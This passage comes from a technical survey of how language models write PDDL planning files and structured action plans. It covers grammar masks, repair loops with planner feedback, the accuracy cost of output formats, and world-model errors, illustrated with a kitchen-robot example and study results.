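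The descriptions in these tests mention each block separately, which people rarely do. Someone might ask a robot to load all 500 cups on the counter, and the problem file would then need 500 facts about where the cups are and another 500 for the goal. With such requests in four domains, even the strongest models often did much worse as the number of objects grew. When the models instead wrote a short Python program that generated the file, using a loop for the repeated facts, the strongest ones succeeded at every size tested. On the larger problems in two of the domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used between 1.5 and almost 4 times as many reasoning tokens to write the PDDL directly as it did to write the program.

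### Adding a grammar for PDDL

PDDL has a strict syntax, so grammar-constrained decoding seems well suited to it. Two studies tried this with models that had to write both the domain file and the problem file from English descriptions, given only the names and arguments of the actions. Both counted a task as solved if the planner found a plan that also worked under the correct PDDL.

In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (May 2025), Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang converted the official definition of PDDL 3.1 into a grammar and enforced it with the Outlines engine. They tested it on Blocksworld with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that does not write out its reasoning first. The grammar removed all syntax errors, but 98% of the outputs still had errors of meaning. They concluded that the grammar lowered performance, and suggested that it may have suppressed the tokens the model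 needed to get the meaning right.

Most of the other experiments used Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, so its scores can't serve as a baseline for the grammar test. With a minimal prompt, it solved 7% of Blocksworld tasks and 57% of Logistics tasks. When the prompt also explained PDDL, it solved 23% and 54%. Returning errors from the planner and a plan validator to the model roughly doubled accuracy in Blocksworld and raised it by up to half in Logistics. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored near zero with every method.

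The doubling may be due more to the extra attempts than to the content of the errors. After three rounds of revision, accuracy only matched that of four independent attempts, which counted as a success if any one of them was right. If the validator's feedback relied on the correct PDDL, as the scoring did, it also provided help that a developer with a new task would not have. In Logistics, though, errors from the planner alone worked as well.

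In the second study, *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found no real benefit from a grammar. Accuracy on Blocksworld was 38% with the grammar and 36% without it, and on Logistics the grammar reduced accuracy to zero. They described the effect as hit or miss, because the constrained model either did about as well as before or made similar mistakes in every problem.

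Revising the PDDL helped far more. The study ran four open-weight models (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air) on Blocksworld and Logistics, for eight combinations of model and domain. With one call each, writing PDDL beat writing a plan directly in five combinations and lost in three. Writing PDDL and then revising it twice with the planner's feedback gave the best result in six. Extra attempts did not explain the whole gain this time, since one draft with one revision beat two independent drafts in three of the four comparisons.

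Having models first write the task as PDDL-style Python code also helped, but only when the translator could handle inexact code. Translating the code into PDDL with QwQ-32B solved 68% of Blocksworld tasks, while a conventional converter that accepted only exact code solved 16%.

The grammar's poor results are unsurprising, because a general PDDL grammar controls brackets and keywords but accepts any name for a fact. It would allow both the invented fact "empty" in GPT-4's Blocksworld file and is-open(cup) in the kitchen. Loula and colleagues' experiment on writing PDDL goals had a similar result, with most of the improvement coming from simulation. Neither of Kagitha and colleagues' studies tried a grammar built from a known domain file. Such a grammar could list the permitted facts and the types of object they apply to, and the earlier results with JSON suggest that this would help more.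 It would still let the model write is-open(dishwasher) when the dishwasher's door is closed.

### DUPLEX: extracting facts and filling in a template

If syntax is the only concern, the language model does not have to write PDDL at all. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEX*, derive a schema from the domain file that lists the valid types and facts. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reads the description and extracts the objects, starting facts and goal as structured data. For a request that does not mention the door, its output in the kitchen might look like this:

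```
{"objects": {"cup": "item", "dishwasher": "container"},
 "init": [["hand-empty"], ["on-counter", "cup"]],
 "goal": [["in", "cup", "dishwasher"]]}
```

An ordinary script checks the data and fills in a PDDL template, so this first file always has correct syntax. Fast Downward then looks for a plan. In the example it finds none, because the dishwasher is recorded as neither open nor closed. The program calls a larger model, GPT-4o, only after such a failure. GPT-4o receives the planner's error, identifies what is missing and edits the problem file, repeating this until the planner succeeds or time runs out.

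Hua and colleagues tested the system on 160 tasks from eight planning competition domains and on 12 household tasks, each of which they ran 50 times.

| Method | Competition domains | Household domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 71.9% | 20.0% |
| DUPLEX, extraction only, with Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| Full DUPLEX, with repairs by GPT-4o | 97.5% | 83.5% |

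The comparison between LLM+P and full DUPLEX is uneven because LLM+P had no chance to repair its files. The extraction-only version of DUPLEX also had a single attempt, and it beat LLM+P with a much smaller model, which is good evidence that extracting facts is easier for a language model than writing PDDL. The household result is less certain because it comes from only 12 different tasks.

Repair helped most where the descriptions left facts out. It raised success from 30.7% to 70.7% in the household cleaning tasks and from 40% to 95% in Visitall, where a robot must visit every cell of a grid.

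But the repair step runs only when the planner fails, and it ends once the planner finds any plan. In the kitchen example, GPT-4o could make the problem solvable by adding either is-closed(dishwasher), which gives the right three-step plan, or is-open(dishwasher), which gives the wrong two-step plan. The planner accepts either. If the final validation also used the generated file, some of DUPLEX's successes could be plans for the wrong task.

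### Repairing the file with planner feedback

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues combined a similar repair loop with training. They generated about 460,000 pairs of English descriptions and solvable problem files from 13 domains and fine-tuned small models on them. At test time, a validator and Fast Downward checked each new file. If either check failed, the program turned the error into instructions for a small edit, and the model could revise the file up to five times.

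In one Logistics example, a file correctly listed the package, truck, starting location and destination but left out the link between two locations. The file parsed, but the truck could not move. The planner's feedback showed the missing link, and adding one fact made the problem solvable.

The table shows the share of problem files that the planner could solve, out of those that parsed.

| Model | Original model | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, with the repair loop |
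|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

For the first three models, nearly all the improvement came from training, and the loop added less than four points. Fine-tuning made gpt-oss-20b worse, and the loop only brought it back to where it had started.

Repair helped much more in DUPLEX, where it added 14 points in the competition domains and 33 in the household ones. This is probably because DUPLEX used a stronger model to fix a weaker model's file, while here each small model had to find its own mistakes. The household descriptions also left out facts that a model with good common sense could supply.

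Jiang and colleagues also compared their trained Llama model, paired with Fast Downward, against frontier models that wrote plans directly. Their system performed best in all three domains they tested, but they point out that the comparison is unequal because only their system had a planner. They had also trained the Llama model on two of the three domains.

Feedback seems to help models fix some errors more than others. Tantakoun and colleagues found that clearer error messages led models to write many more domain files that parsed. The models recovered well from syntax errors but often failed to fix others, such as mismatched types, even when the message described them.

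### What the planner gains and what it loses

Given enough time, a sound and complete planner either finds a plan that works for the file it receives or proves that none exists, which a retry loop cannot do. The search usually takes little compute, as Fast Downward's speed on Blocksworld showed. DUPLEX's extraction model ran on a single desktop graphics card.

Some planners can also guarantee a plan with the lowest total cost. Liu and colleagues had a robot take a mustard bottle from a coffee table to the pantry and throw away a soup can on a side table along the way. GPT-4 planned to deliver the bottle first and come back for the can, at a total cost of 31. Using the distances in the problem file, the planner found a plan with a cost of 22. The robot carried the bottle to the side table, put it down, threw the can in the recycling bin there, then picked the bottle up again and took it to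 the pantry.

That plan is optimal only for the costs in the file, and the planner does not account for any preference the file leaves out. Suppose a user asks the kitchen robot to clear the counter, and the model translates this as a goal in which on-counter(cup) is false. The shortest plan has one step, grab(cup), and leaves the robot holding the cup. A language model planning directly would probably put the cup somewhere sensible, and the masked search of Albinhassan and colleagues can keep some of this common sense. A classical planner needs each preference written as a goal or a cost, and the models in Rosa and colleagues' tests sometimes omitted costs or got them wrong.

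Some requests also have no obvious formal version. A robot can test whether a cup is in the dishwasher, but "make the kitchen nice for guests" does not specify a set of goal states until someone decides what it means. Even with simpler requests, users do not know which facts the domain file contains. Most of the tests avoid this difficulty by using descriptions close to PDDL. For example, a typical Blocksworld description lists the clear blocks and mentions that the hand is empty. A reviewer of Kagitha and colleagues' 2026 study objected that real users would not know the names of the actions. Kagitha and colleagues replied that existing benchmarks all share this convention and that their study concerns translating a specification, not working out how the world behaves.

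A user who cannot write PDDL may still spot a mistake in it. Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the generated problem to the user in ordinary language and correcting it through follow-up questions, though they did not test this. In the kitchen example, the program could tell the user before planning that the generated problem lists the dishwasher as open and loading the first cup as the only goal. The user could then correct both errors, which a planner or plan checker would not have found.

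## What output constraints cost in reasoning

A planner accepts only PDDL and a robot's controller accepts only a list of actions, so most planning systems make the language model write in a fixed format. Several studies have found that models reason worse when they have to do this.

A model may reason worse under an output constraint for three reasons, which often occur together. Suppose a developer wants the kitchen plan as JSON. Asking for JSON in the prompt may make the model work less carefully. The developer may also turn on a mask, which removes tokens that the model would have chosen. Finally, if the format contains only a list of actions, the model has to choose its first action before it has worked out that opening the dishwasher needs an empty hand. A better mask would help only if the mask is causing the problem. The developer can fix the third problem by letting the model reason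 before it writes the list.

### The first measurements

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The models answered in ordinary text, in a format requested by the prompt, or in a JSON mode that ensures valid JSON. They also tried answering in ordinary text and then converting the answer in a second call. On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally gave worse results, but converting the answer afterwards made almost no difference. On classification tasks, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often did as well as ordinary text or better.

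When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. At least part of the performance loss on this task therefore came from the field order, which a developer can change.

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer service that enforces a complete schema. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 82.9% to 81.8% on tracking shuffled objects, but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on the last-letter task. Rewording the prompt changed the scores by about as much.

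### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models the same format request with and without a mask. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with a reasoning field before the answer. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three kinds of task, with the models' separate thinking mode turned off.

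| Model | Free text | Change with a format request | Change with a request and a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
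| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have open weights, and all of them lost accuracy on average. Most of the loss appeared when the prompt asked for the format but no mask enforced it. Of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. The request alone produced the effect in 36 of these, and the other three showed it only with the mask. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt did not remove most of the loss.

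Asking for formatted output seems to reduce accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Formatting was most likely to turn a right answer wrong when the two answers differed greatly in length. So even when the format includes a field for reasoning, the model may not use it fully.

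Reasoning before formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the model answered in free text and reformatted the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and fell in two. Turning on thinking mode, in which the model reasons before its visible answer, improved accuracy in 43 combinations and reduced it in 11.

Three of the four closed models had no loss from the request. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to size, general training or specific training on formats. Specific training can help. The training method in *GrammarRL* improved masked greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, without human-written example outputs.

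Such robustness may apply only to familiar formats. With a mask for JSON, GPT-5.4 nano did about as well as in free text. With a mask for XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same XML format.

### When the format uses up the room

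Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in those tests, but it lost 36 percentage points in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026). Fan used harder mathematics problems and a much longer JSON schema, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. The prompt requested this format, and no mask enforced it. Haiku solved 88.7% of the problems in free text and 52.5% in JSON. It solved 80.7% when a third prompt asked for the same details in ordinary prose, so the longer instructions explain only a small part of the loss.

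Most of the remaining drop came from the token limit. Haiku reached the 2,048-token limit in 49% of its JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192, it solved 84.0%, less than five points below its free-text score. But GPT-4o mini's score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without the model ever reaching the limit, and raising the limit didn't help.

Fan also varied the schema. GPT-4o solved 56.3% of the problems in free text, 17.0% when the JSON contained only an answer, and 58.7% when it also contained one reasoning field. With the full set of fields, its score fell to 42.3%. The answer-only schema lowered the other three models' scores by at most about five points, perhaps because no mask prevented them from reasoning before the JSON. When GPT-4o mini had to respond with a function call, it wrote no visible reasoning first and solved only 10%.

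Stronger models had less trouble with output formats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format. However, a later repeat with the longest schema scored near 60%, which Fan attributes to a change in the service. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. With thinking mode on, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

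### Wrong answers in a valid format

Small models have the least spare capacity, and developers use them on phones and robots where a larger model would not fit. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. One condition requested JSON in the prompt, and another used a mask to enforce an answer-only schema.

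The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers given without the mask were in malformed JSON that software could not have used. The share of outputs that were both correct and usable was 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. The larger change was in the share of outputs that were valid but wrong, which rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. With the mask, a parser would therefore accept errors that it would otherwise have caught.

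A second test resembles one step of a plan. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a call to a calendar tool, which mostly means copying the details into the right fields. All 200 outputs fitted the schema both with and without the mask, but 91.5% were correct without the mask and only 48.0% with it. Every failure included a wrong duration. In one case, the request was for 30 minutes and the model wrote 180.

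One of the three models, SmolLM2, instead became more accurate with the mask, because it often failed to produce usable JSON without one. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports mostly gains in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On 14 tasks such as reading the items on a receipt, the XGrammar engine raised the content score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. These tasks need little reasoning, and many of the original errors were simple, such as writing a price as text instead of a number.

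The mask could not supply missing steps. When a request needed both a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without the mask. The mask did not prevent this because the schema allowed a list with one call. Llama 3.2 1B included the email, but the email's body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### The same prompt and the same format

If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, a mask should not reduce accuracy at all. Nguyen and colleagues prove this in a paper from October 2026. Let r be the prompt together with the reasoning the model has already written, and let y = (y₁, …, y_T) be a correct answer that the format allows. A mask divides the probability of each token in y by Z, the total probability of the tokens allowed at that point, so

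q(y | r) = p(y | r) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) ≥ p(y | r)

The inequality holds because no Z is greater than 1. Suppose the kitchen model has finished reasoning and has a 60% chance of starting the list of actions and a 40% chance of starting with "Here is the plan", which the robot's software would reject. If 80% of its lists are successful plans, it succeeds 48% of the time without a mask and 80% of the time with a mask that only forces it to start the list.

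The same argument applies to tasks with several successful plans, as long as the grammar allows all of them, although the mask can still change how likely those plans are relative to each other. It also applies to greedy decoding, because the most likely token stays the most likely when the mask removes others.

The proof does not cover a mask on the reasoning itself, which can change what the model concludes. It also does not apply if the grammar excludes correct answers. That may partly explain why a syntax mask alone made Llama 3 8B fail nearly all its VirtualHome tasks.

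Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models and capped the reasoning at 600 tokens in most tasks. The table gives their results for five of the models on joining the last letters of four names. In the first two columns, the whole response is JSON with a reasoning field before the answer. In the last two, the model reasons in free text and then writes a short JSON answer. The mask also requires the answer to have exactly four letters.

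| Model | All JSON, no mask | All JSON, mask | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, mask on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 9.8% | 54.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

The mask improved accuracy for every model and every way of responding. Part of the gain comes from strict scoring, which counted correct JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure. With free reasoning, Llama 3 8B's score did not change when the mask enforced only the JSON format, and the four-letter rule added all 17.4 points. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the rule, it answered "oyaa".

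The table also shows that a reasoning field can be a poor substitute for free reasoning. Llama 3 8B had such a field in both JSON conditions and still answered almost no questions correctly. For the largest model, the choice between the two made a difference of less than three points once a mask was in place.

### Where the results still conflict

Most of these findings are consistent with one another. Asking for a format often makes a weaker model reason less or reason badly, and an answer-only format may prevent it from reasoning at all. Masking the answer after the reasoning is finished usually helps. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the mask added an average loss of 1.6 points, but this is compatible with the proof because their mask also covered the reasoning. For example, their XML grammar did not allow < and > in the reasoning text, although mathematics often needs them.

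The calendar result is harder to explain. All of the model's outputs fitted the schema even without a mask, so a mask that removed only invalid text should not have changed them. Many engines also fix the order of the fields and the spacing between them, which JSON Schema leaves open, so the mask may have blocked the layout the model would have used. Ray did not test this explanation, but SmolLM2's accuracy on the short problems changed when a different engine enforced the same schema.

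Studies also disagree about the main cause. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes the loss to the decoder, while Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of it to the prompt. These studies use different models, engines and scoring rules, and scoring alone can greatly change the measured accuracy. In another of Verma's experiments, three rules for finding the final number in the same set of Qwen3-8B answers gave accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. A comparison between free text and JSON can therefore partly measure how well the scoring program extracts answers from each format.

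### What a model can compute without intermediate steps

Theory also supports letting a model reason before it answers. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) consider a grammar that allows only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The length of the longest output caps the number of steps the model can take, however long the question is.

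Earlier work had shown that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce one such step. Its gates can count how many of their inputs are on, and its size grows only polynomially with input length. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a fixed number of steps stays within this class, so a model restricted to a finite grammar from its first token can solve only problems in TC⁰.

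Researchers believe that deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a directed graph lies outside TC⁰. This is the basic planning problem when all the states are already listed. In the kitchen, the points are the five reachable states and the arrows are the actions. The limit disappears if the model can write as many intermediate steps as it needs, because a suitable network can then imitate any ordinary computer program one step at a time.

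The result describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so it does not show that any particular model will fail on a small kitchen planning problem. It covers plan formats with a fixed maximum length and a fixed set of names. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether it extends to grammars with infinitely many outputs, such as action lists of any length. The result does not apply to a model that reasons before masking begins.

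CRANE remedies this by adding a part for reasoning in front of the original grammar. It lets the model write freely until the model produces an opening marker, applies the grammar until the closing marker, and then lets the model write freely again. The prompt explains the markers and gives examples.

CRANE was the most accurate method for all nine models tested on mathematics problems whose answers are formulas. It beat the grammar alone by 3 to 18 percentage points and free reasoning without a grammar by 2 to 10. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CRANE solved 38% of the problems, while the other two methods each solved 29%. On a second task, translating sentences into logic, a grammar that covered the whole output beat free reasoning for all three models tested, but this grammar still allowed the model to reason in comments.

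### Planning in a grid world

There is little evidence from planning itself. Grammar masks had no real benefit when models wrote PDDL, and only one of the studies here compares formats for plans. *Impact of decoding methods in LLMs on the correctness of agent action* (Omelchenko and Strukov, 2025) uses Minigrid, a set of two-dimensional worlds where an agent must find a key and open a door. In the harder versions, the key is or may be inside a box. A plan is a JSON list of one to seven actions, such as exploring, going to an object or picking it up.

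The experiment covered ten open models with up to 30 billion parameters, each run in three conditions: without a mask, with a mask for the plan, and with a mask that also allowed a reasoning field. The score was the share of the reference plan that the model matched before its first mistake, so a plan that got only the first two of three steps right scored 67%. The table shows the average relative change in this score from unmasked to masked output.

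| Model | Change in plan accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +151.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | +69.9% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | +44.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +19.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | +4.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | +3.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Scored zero without the mask |

These are relative changes, so a rise from 20% to 50% would appear as +150%. Much of the improvement came from making plans readable by software. Without the mask, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and Gemma 3n E4B broke the format more than half the time. In the world where the key might or might not be in a box, both DeepSeek models used all 4,096 allowed tokens on reasoning and never wrote a plan. A higher limit might have reduced their disadvantage.

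The mask also made planning much faster. Without it, Qwen3 4B took 17 to 25 times as long to produce a plan and Qwen3 30B 6 to 8 times as long, because both wrote long passages of reasoning despite instructions not to. Qwen3 30B was just as accurate without that reasoning, which suggests that these tasks were too easy to require it. In one case, where the key was in the box, a reasoning field still made DeepSeek-R1 8B's plans much more accurate.

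The program scored each plan by comparing it with a reference plan rather than simulating it, so a different plan that also opened the door would have scored poorly.

### Where to start the constraint in a plan

When a task requires reasoning, the mask should start at the first token of the plan. The kitchen model can first work out in free text that it has to open the dishwasher before it picks up the cup, and the program can then impose the grammar from the opening bracket. A mask that tracks preconditions can also wait until the plan starts, because the state changes only when the model writes an action in the plan.

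The program needs a reliable signal for when to switch from free reasoning to constrained output. CRANE switches when the model writes a marker, which the model may omit. Nguyen and colleagues switch when the model is about to end its response, or when the reasoning reaches a set length. Their method added fewer than 15 tokens, while a second call to reformat the answer nearly doubled the number of tokens. A second call is still useful with a closed model whose service accepts a schema but doesn't let the developer turn the mask on partway through a response.

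If the service applies the schema from the first token and the model has no separate thinking mode, the schema should include a single plain-text reasoning field before the plan. Fan's results suggest that adding fields for the approach, known values and verification can make a weaker model perform worse. A model that thinks before its visible output probably doesn't need the reasoning field, though none of these studies tested that with plans. For short, easy plans, omitting the reasoning may save most of the generation time without reducing accuracy.

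The developer also has to leave enough tokens for the plan. In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B used all 256 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and never reached the answer, so its accuracy was 8.4%. A separate, lower limit on reasoning prevents this, but that limit has to be high enough for the hardest plans the robot will need.

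## When the world model is wrong or incomplete

A language model that reasons freely and then writes its plan under a mask will follow every rule in the world model, including the mistaken ones. The same is true of tree search, plan checkers and classical planners. The guarantees of all these methods apply only to the world as the world model describes it.

As Albinhassan and colleagues point out, such a guarantee holds in the robot's actual surroundings only if the rules are correct, each action has a predictable result, and the recorded starting state is right about every fact the plan depends on. Mistakes about other facts do no harm. For example, the robot can still load the first cup if its records put a second cup in the wrong cupboard.

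### Three errors in the kitchen

Suppose the engineer who writes the kitchen's domain file forgets that put-in(cup, dishwasher) needs an open door. The planner returns a two-step plan, grab(cup) then put-in(cup, dishwasher), which is shorter than any plan that works. A mask built from the same file allows this plan and a plan checker accepts it, so the robot pushes the cup against the closed door.

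An extra precondition has the opposite effect. Suppose the engineer worries that the robot will bump into the open door and adds is-closed(dishwasher) to the preconditions of grab(cup). The robot can no longer grab the cup after opening the door, and if it grabs the cup first, it has no free hand to open the door. The file now rules out the correct three-step plan, and the planner reports that the task is impossible.

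The action rules may also be right while the starting state is wrong, as when a problem file lists a closed dishwasher as open. The resulting plan is valid for the listed state, but it skips the step of opening the door and fails in the real kitchen. A missing precondition can produce the same plan, so the failure alone isn't enough to tell which mistake to fix.

Write pre_M(a) for the preconditions of action a in the world model and pre_W(a) for its real ones, and suppose that the effects and the starting state are correct. Then:

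- If pre_M(a) ⊆ pre_W(a) for every action, the model accepts every plan that really is valid, but may also accept impossible ones.
- If pre_M(a) ⊇ pre_W(a) for every action, every plan the model accepts really is valid, but the model may reject good ones.

Missing preconditions can therefore break soundness, and extra ones can break completeness. A wrong effect can do either. If grab(cup) failed to delete hand-empty, the model would allow plans in which the robot opens the door with a full hand. If open(dishwasher) failed to add is-open(dishwasher), the model would rule out every plan that puts something in the dishwasher.

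### Preconditions that the prompt leaves out

Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured how much of an action model a program can recover from the text of a task. They took every action in the VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR reference plans, looked up its declared preconditions, and checked whether the prompt contained the facts needed to encode them. VirtualHome prompts contained those facts for 82% of the preconditions, and BEHAVIOR prompts for only 24%. A VirtualHome prompt has about 11 tags that give properties of objects, such as whether the robot can grab or open them, while a BEHAVIOR prompt has none.

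To fill the gap, they used BEHAVIOR's published taxonomy of objects, which records abilities such as being openable, and added a few general rules. But the rules gave a usable ability to only 43 of the 148 kinds of object mentioned in the reference plans. Books, candles and jars were among those left without one.

The rules were also too strict for some tasks, rejecting 17 of the 100 reference plans, each because of a single action. For example, one rule treats buckets and baskets as having no lid to open. This is true of real buckets, but the simulator that scores the plans allows them to be opened, and the benchmark's reference plans do so. When its rules made a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl used only the syntax mask, so its guarantee about preconditions did not cover those 17 tasks.

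A world model that encodes the prompt faithfully can still misrepresent the environment. VirtualHome's prompts list plugging in an appliance as an available action, but the program that scores action plans does not accept it, and four of Meta-Ctrl's plans failed for this reason. Fast Downward's poor results on these benchmarks had a similar cause.

### Objects that the robot does not see

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, most of the remaining errors were in the starting state. Albinhassan and colleagues attributed each failed task to the earliest cause that prevented success. Averaged over the three model sizes, the robot failed to record a usable state in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. It recorded a usable state but missed the goal in 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks and no VirtualHome tasks.

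In a typical failure, a fork blended into the tabletop, and the vision-language model recognized it only from close up. If the recorded state contains no fork, the search cannot produce a plan that uses one. Another look at the table might fix this, but better rules or a longer search would not.

Small error rates in perception add up. If a plan depends on 20 facts and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. Albinhassan and colleagues' robot did much better, partly because it looked for facts relevant to the goal and checked object locations from several viewpoints.

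### Having a language model draft the action model

Traditionally, an expert writes the action model by hand, which takes time and a good knowledge of both PDDL and the robot. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write a first draft for people to correct. GPT-4 received a description of one action at a time, and the kinds of fact it had already defined, and wrote the action's preconditions and effects. It then revisited every action with the full list of facts, because a fact defined for a later action may matter to an earlier one.

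Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's drafts of 41 actions. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions or effects. For instance, the draft of the pick-up action didn't account for other objects being stacked on top, even though GPT-4 had already defined the facts needed to express this.

GPT-4 corrected all the factual errors after 59 messages in ordinary English, such as a reminder that the robot can't pick up food after mashing it. A language model can also translate the PDDL into English, so the person giving feedback doesn't have to read PDDL. With the corrected domains, Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all of the logistics tasks. All the failures came from mistranslated goals.

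The human corrections were essential. Kienle, Alt and colleagues (2025) repeated the method in *LODGE* with the newer GPT-4.1-mini, but fixed only syntax errors by hand. The resulting domains solved none of 45 tasks. Many used two separate facts for one property, such as appliance-on and appliance-off, and had actions that updated only one of the two.

### Telling a plausible domain from a correct one

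Newer systems replace the human reviewer with automatic feedback. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote each action, then revised it after a rule-based program checked the syntax and a language model checked the meaning. Classical planners then tried to solve one example problem with the whole domain. If they all failed, several language-model agents discussed the planners' error messages and proposed changes, for up to three rounds.

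On ten further problems in each of ten domains, planners solved 95% with the domains written by DeepSeek-v4-flash and 93% with those written by GPT-5-mini, compared with 53% and 71% when the domains were written in a single pass. But in Barman, a drink-mixing domain that has by far the most preconditions and effects, the rates were only 47% and 33%.

A problem counts as solved in these scores if a planner finds any plan in the generated domain. The kitchen domain that lets the robot put a cup through a closed door would score 100%. Liu and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the correct preconditions and effects that appear in the generated domain. Average coverage was between 97% and 99%, but they warn that high coverage does not guarantee a valid domain. Coverage does not penalize extra preconditions, and one missing effect can block a whole class of plans. In Barman, GPT-5-mini's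 domains covered more than 90% of both preconditions and effects, but the planner solved only a third of the problems.

A better test is to run the plan in an environment that the system could not consult while writing the domain. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) builds such a test with 106 problems from four domains. Its agent receives an English description that omits the preconditions and effects, and writes the PDDL domain and problem files. It can edit the files, check their syntax, run Fast Downward, or ask a critic for feedback, in any order. The critic is a language model that compares the plan with the English description without seeing the PDDL, so that it evaluates the plan rather than the notation.

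The table gives the outcomes with DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Outcome | Full system | Without the critic |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL has syntax errors | 0 | 3 |
| PDDL parses, but the planner finds no plan | 2 | 2 |
| Planner finds a plan, but it fails in the environment | 9 | 28 |
| Plan works in the environment | 95 | 73 |

Without the critic, the planner found a plan for 101 of the 106 problems, but only 73 of the plans worked. The same language model got 79 right when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plans itself. Adding the critic raised the planner's number of working plans to 95 but used about twice as many output tokens.

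The critic helped most in a domain where a robot sorts colored rings onto pegs. It raised success there from 40% to 93%, because without it the generated domains often let the robot move a ring from underneath another one. GPT-4 had made nearly the same mistake about stacked objects three years earlier.

A critic of this kind gives no guarantee, and it is less reliable when the model is weaker. When Gemma 4 31B filled every role, 31 of the 106 problems ended with a plan that failed in the environment. Laule and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

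Running a plan in the environment tests only the rules that the plan uses. It can also miss an extra precondition if the planner finds another way to the goal. A developer can find such errors by checking known good plans against the generated domain. Yidou-Weng and colleagues did this and found that their rules rejected 17 reference plans. The table shows the four tests applied to the three kitchen errors. The four actions have seven correct preconditions in total.

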